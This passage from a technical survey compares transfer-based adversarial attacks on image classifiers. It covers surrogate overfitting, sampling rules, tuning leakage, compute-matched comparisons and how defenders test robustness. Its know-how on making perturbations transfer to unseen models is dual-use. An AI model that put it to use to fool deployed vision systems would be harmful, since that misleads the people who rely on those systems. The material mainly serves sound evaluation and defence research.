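The attacker minimises this loss, so the second term discourages reliance on important parameters. It penalises total importance rather than unevenness, although Su and colleagues describe it as equalising importance. Their measurements of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parameters are equally important and near 1 when a few dominate, are better evidence of equalisation. The coefficient was 0.32 for DIM and 0.08 for RaPA. However, spreading importance evenly is not sufficient for transfer, since Admix had a lower coefficient than CFM (0.12 against 0.19) and transferred much less often.

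Every attack ran for 1,000 iterations with five gradients per step, so extra computation does not explain RaPA's lead over the strongest competing attack, which averaged 33.3% on the same six targets. Changing the surrogate is therefore an alternative to widening the transformation range when perturbations overfit.

### Selection rules that follow the surrogate too closely

A rule that uses the surrogate to decide where to compute gradients may only learn more about the surrogate. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compared two such rules with random sampling. All three versions compute 20 gradients per step at points near the current example. For each point, the attacker draws noise $n_i$ uniformly between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$ for every pixel, then computes the gradient $g_i$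 at

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{random:}\quad & x_t^{adv}+n_i,\\
\text{momentum-guided:}\quad & x_t^{adv}+|n_i|\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{k<i}g_k\Big),\\
\text{gradient-guided:}\quad & x_t^{adv}+|n_i|\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}).
\end{aligned}$$

The guided versions keep the random distances but choose the direction for each pixel, using either all earlier gradients from the same step or only the latest one. These are the untargeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

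| Sampling | Surrogate | Average on eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Momentum-guided | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Gradient-guided | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Momentum guidance shows signs of overfitting. Compared with random sampling, it gains 0.2 points on the surrogate but loses about 5 on other models, so a test on the surrogate alone would have favored it. Niu and colleagues attribute the loss to the first few gradients, which largely fix the direction of the gradient sum and leave later samples with little variety. Gradient guidance uses only the latest gradient, so the direction can keep changing.

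Their broader explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the finished example. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 at a narrow peak and 2 a short distance away. If the target's loss has the same shape but its peak lies slightly to one side, the example may reach only 2 on the target. A broad peak where the loss falls from 6 to 5 would work better, and one where it falls from 9 to 8 better still. By this account, plain momentum finds high but narrow peaks, while PGN, an attack that penalises steep gradients, finds broad but lower ones. Gradient guidance is meant to find peaks that are both broad and high.

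The loss plots fit this account, but each averages only 32 examples. Plots also can't show that the shape of the loss causes the transfer. The sampling comparison is stronger evidence that the rule works. The default ζ is twice the perturbation budget, so the guided samples lie 16/255 away on average at each pixel, in a consistent direction, while random displacements tend to cancel out. That difference alone can't explain the gain, because momentum guidance uses the same distances and does worse than random sampling.

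The result is also relevant to whether to favour low or high loss. Gradient guidance moves samples towards higher loss, while RAP searches for nearby noise that lowers it. In the same study, RAP averaged 46.1% on the eight other models, below random sampling. But this is not a controlled test of the two directions, because RAP uses a single gradient at the worst point it finds, while the sampling methods average 20 gradients.

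Before running full attacks, a tester can check a selection rule by making a trial update with each candidate transformation on a hundred partly finished examples and measuring how much the loss rises on a model other than the surrogate. If the rule's preferred candidates raise that loss no more than the others, the rule is probably not worth its computation. Surrogate scores can even mislead, as they did for uncropped images in Li and colleagues' tests on vision-language models.

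### Gains that disappear on the test models

Tuning on other models avoids that problem but can overfit to those models. In Liang and Pun's results for frequency noise (SSA) with ViT-S/16 as the surrogate, the re-tuned setting at 100 iterations gained 0.6 points on the eight validation models but lost 1.8 points on the eight test models.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates its advantage. If eight settings are equally good and each average has an independent error of half a point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.7 points better than it is. This could explain the gain of 0.6. It is a weaker explanation for the loss of 1.8, because equally good settings would do about equally well on new models. The new setting probably suited the validation models but not the others.

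One remedy is to require a gain of at least one point before replacing a default, which would have kept the official setting here. This threshold would also reject some small but real improvements, since re-tuning gained only about 0.9 points on average across the untargeted tests. Another remedy is to swap the two groups of models, tuning on the second and testing on the first. A setting that wins in both directions is more likely to work on a third group. The tester can also prefer a value whose neighbours score nearly as well, since an isolated peak is more likely to be noise.

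Many published attacks skip the separate test. RaPA's main results, for example, remove 5% of parameters, the same rate at which its average attack success rate over 16 target models peaked, at 72.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The 72.4% is therefore a validation result. The mean over removal rates from 1% to 9% was 66.3%. RaPA still beat its rivals by more than two points at removal rates from 3% to 7%, so its lead does not depend on finding the exact peak.

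The default sampling radius in gradient guidance was chosen in a similar way. It is the radius at which attack success peaked on ordinary models that also appear in the main results. Attack success on the adversarially trained models was still rising at that radius, so a tester attacking defended models would have chosen a larger one.

### Rankings that changed under common settings

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that new attacks often used more copies of the input than the older attacks they were reported to beat. They gave five attacks the same number of copies and found that the oldest, DIM, did best and TIM was often second. The order held with 1, 5 and 20 copies, using Inception v3 as the surrogate.

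The table compares their later results, from 2022, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The 2022 averages were calculated from the published results and cover three undefended targets. The benchmark averages cover 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. Variance tuning (VT) corrects each gradient using gradients at noisy points nearby.

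| Attack | Five copies each, 2022 | Benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 89.3% | 49.6% |
| TIM | 85.3% | 38.8% |
| VT | 85.0% | 52.7% |
| SIM | 80.4% | 47.9% |
| Admix | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Admix moves from last place to first. The benchmark fixes the budget, number of iterations, step size and surrogate, but not the number of copies. DIM normally computes one gradient per step, while Admix averages several. The two studies also differ in other ways, since the 2022 attacks ran for 50 iterations without momentum and the benchmark attacks ran for ten with momentum. Still, DEM, which extends DIM to several copies, scores 68.1% in the benchmark, well above Admix, which suggests that the number of copies matters a great deal.

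DEM also outscores seven of the 15 transformation attacks that come after it in the benchmark's chronological list, and ties with one. Three of those seven score between 39.7% and 41.8%, barely above the 38.3% for plain momentum. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VT, ten score lower than VT, and three of those ten score lower than plain momentum. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier papers for leaving out strong baselines. They also note that several papers compared a transformation attack only with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker.

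Some of these reversals may still reflect unequal computation. VT samples many points per step, whereas several attacks ranked below it do not. GI, which builds up momentum before the attack begins, scores 44.7% in the benchmark against VT's 52.7%, but in Niu and colleagues' timings it processed 31.3 images per second and VT only 4.7. The attack that scores higher under the benchmark's settings therefore may not be the better use of computation. The benchmark paper recommends that future studies report how much computation each attack uses.

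The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. OPS is well ahead of L2T for untargeted attacks, but L2T leads 56.6% to 37.7% for targeted attacks with 300 iterations. The benchmark's text ranks Everywhere Attack, which fills the image with small regions that each suggest the chosen class, first among targeted transformation attacks, but it averages only 41.3% in the accompanying table. Because L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, a study of new targeted methods could easily leave out its strongest baseline.

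*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, and found that studies often gave a new attack more knowledge than its baselines. In one case, the new attack could both query the target and use surrogate models. The original claim no longer held when the researchers gave the weaker baseline surrogate models too. Tuning should also be fair, so if a new attack uses eight validation models to set its range, the older attacks should have access to them as well.

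### A procedure for comparing two attacks

The tester should report each family of target models separately and leave the surrogate out of the averages. In one of Niu and colleagues' targeted tests, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, GI had the highest published average, at 10.9%, compared with 9.8% for gradient guidance. But nearly all of GI's score came from the surrogate. On the eight other models, GI averaged 0.1% and gradient guidance 1.5%.

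An average over other models can also hide differences between model families. Niu and colleagues compared gradient guidance with neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), a technique that MEF also uses. The table shows the averages for convolutional networks and transformers, excluding the surrogate, Inception v3.

| Attack | Three convolutional targets | Two transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| NCS | 81.7% | 38.8% |
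| Gradient guidance | 83.6% | 33.4% |

Which attack is better depends on the target's architecture. An attacker who expects a convolutional target might choose gradient guidance, and one who expects a transformer should choose NCS.

These figures are means of ten runs with different random seeds. Including the surrogate, the published averages were 70.4% for NCS (range ±0.3 points) and 69.6% for gradient guidance (range ±0.7 points). The ranges overlap, so a single run could have put either attack ahead. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the difference was almost 9 points, and one seed would have been enough to rank them. The tester can therefore start with three seeds and add more only where the results are close. Every attack should use the same images and model weights. The tester should also say which weights were used, because newer public versions of ResNet are more robust than the old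 ones, according to Wang and colleagues.

Next, the tester checks the budget on the image that the target actually receives:

$$\max_j\big|x^{saved}_j-x_j\big|\le 16.$$

The index $j$ runs over all pixels and colour channels, and $x$ must be the original image. Measuring from an image that the attack has already blurred or rotated would miss the first part of the change, as happens with GADT. The attacker should save the example before testing it, because a study that keeps fractional pixel values may report successes that rounding would undo. Wang and colleagues recommend PNG or JPEG files, but PNG is safer because JPEG compression alters the perturbation and can restore the correct label.

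Two attacks with the same maximum change per pixel can differ in visibility. With that maximum set to 16, Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 24.9 decibels for momentum and 28.0 for DIM without momentum, which correspond to typical changes of about 14.6 and 10.2 per pixel. Momentum moved more pixels close to the limit, so some of its advantage over attacks without it may come from making larger changes within that limit. Reporting PSNR alongside the success rate would reveal such a difference.

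The main control for an attack that selects transformations is to draw them at random from the same range, with the same number of copies and the same gradient normalisation. A second control takes the values the selection rule chose during a complete run and shuffles them among images and steps. This keeps the average strength unchanged but breaks the link between each value and the image and step it was chosen for. If the shuffled version succeeds as often as the original, the rule has produced a good range of values, and a fixed distribution would work just as well.

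### Ten copies against twenty

Suppose attack A uses 10 copies per step and attack B uses 20, both for ten iterations. A needs 100 gradients per image and B needs 200. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Attack | Copies | Iterations | Gradients per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 10 | 10 | 100 | 84% |
| B, default | 20 | 10 | 200 | 87% |
| A, more copies | 20 | 10 | 200 | 88% |
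| A, more iterations | 10 | 20 | 200 | 86% |
| B, fewer copies | 10 | 10 | 100 | 82% |

Attack B leads by three points with the default settings, but attack A leads by two points when both use 100 gradients. At 200 gradients, A leads only if it uses the extra gradients for more copies. The tester should therefore try several ways of dividing the same total number of gradients for each attack, choose the best one on the validation models, and report its result on the test models.

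Selecting transformation parameters adds forward passes that a count of gradients leaves out. Computing a gradient takes about as long as three forward passes. If attack A also measures the loss of every copy after each update, it uses the equivalent of four forward passes per copy instead of three. Attack B's 20 copies take the equivalent of 60 forward passes per step, and in that time A can process only 15 copies.

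Tuning also takes computation. Testing 17 settings of A on 1,000 images takes 1.7 million gradients. This adds only 17 gradients per image if the attacker later processes 100,000 images. If the attacker has only 1,000 images to process, it adds 1,700 per image, and a fair comparison would allow B the same number of extra gradients.

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time, since a real attacker wants the highest success rate within the time available. They found that some attacks could complete more iterations in the same time and succeed more often. Gradient counts are only a rough guide to running time. In Niu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, plain momentum used 10 gradients per image and processed 43.5 images per second, while gradient guidance used 200 and processed 4.9, so 20 times as many gradients took only about nine times as long. PGN drew the same 20 samples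 per step as gradient guidance but ran at half the speed, presumably because it needs a second gradient for each sample. Since running time depends on the hardware and batch size, a study should report both running time and gradient count.

### What a failed default attack shows

A defender who finds that one standard attack rarely succeeds has learned little about other attacks. If none of 1,000 adversarial examples succeeds, the same attack would probably succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar images, but an attack that uses a different surrogate model or a wider range of transformation parameters could succeed more often.

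Zhao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of surrogate can matter. One adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of their images without any attack. DIM's success rate against it was 22.9%, so the attack added almost nothing. When they crafted examples on an adversarially trained surrogate, the success rate rose to 62.0%. Against an ordinary VGG-19, however, that attack succeeded on 68.7% of images, compared with 99.1% for DIM. A defender who picked the attack that did best on ordinary models would have missed the one that did better against the adversarially trained network.

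The kind of transformation can matter just as much. The benchmark includes DiffPure, a diffusion-based defence of the kind that Liu and Wei studied. With the same surrogate and budget, DIM succeeds against it 19.9% of the time, BSR 32.4% and OPS 88.9%, so testing with DIM alone would have made DiffPure look robust.

When adversarial examples fail to fool a defended model, the defender should run the same examples against an undefended network of the same architecture. If they fail there too, the attack is too weak to test the defence. If they succeed, the defender can try stronger transformation ranges, longer runs and other surrogate models, including adversarially trained ones. The defender should count an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. For example, if two attacks each fool the model on a different 20% of images, 40% of the images are vulnerable.

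An evaluator should also attack the model directly with full access to its gradients. This attacker knows more than one who relies on transfer, so with the same budget the direct attack should do at least as well. If a transfer attack does better, the direct attack was probably badly designed or the defence hides useful gradients. Zhao and colleagues make a related argument that DiffPure gives a false sense of security. Its designers claimed high robustness to direct attacks, but two transfer attacks succeeded against it 62.0% and 69.4% of the time. However, those attacks had a budget of 16/255, and tests with full access usually allow smaller changes, so the two findings conflict only if the budgets match.
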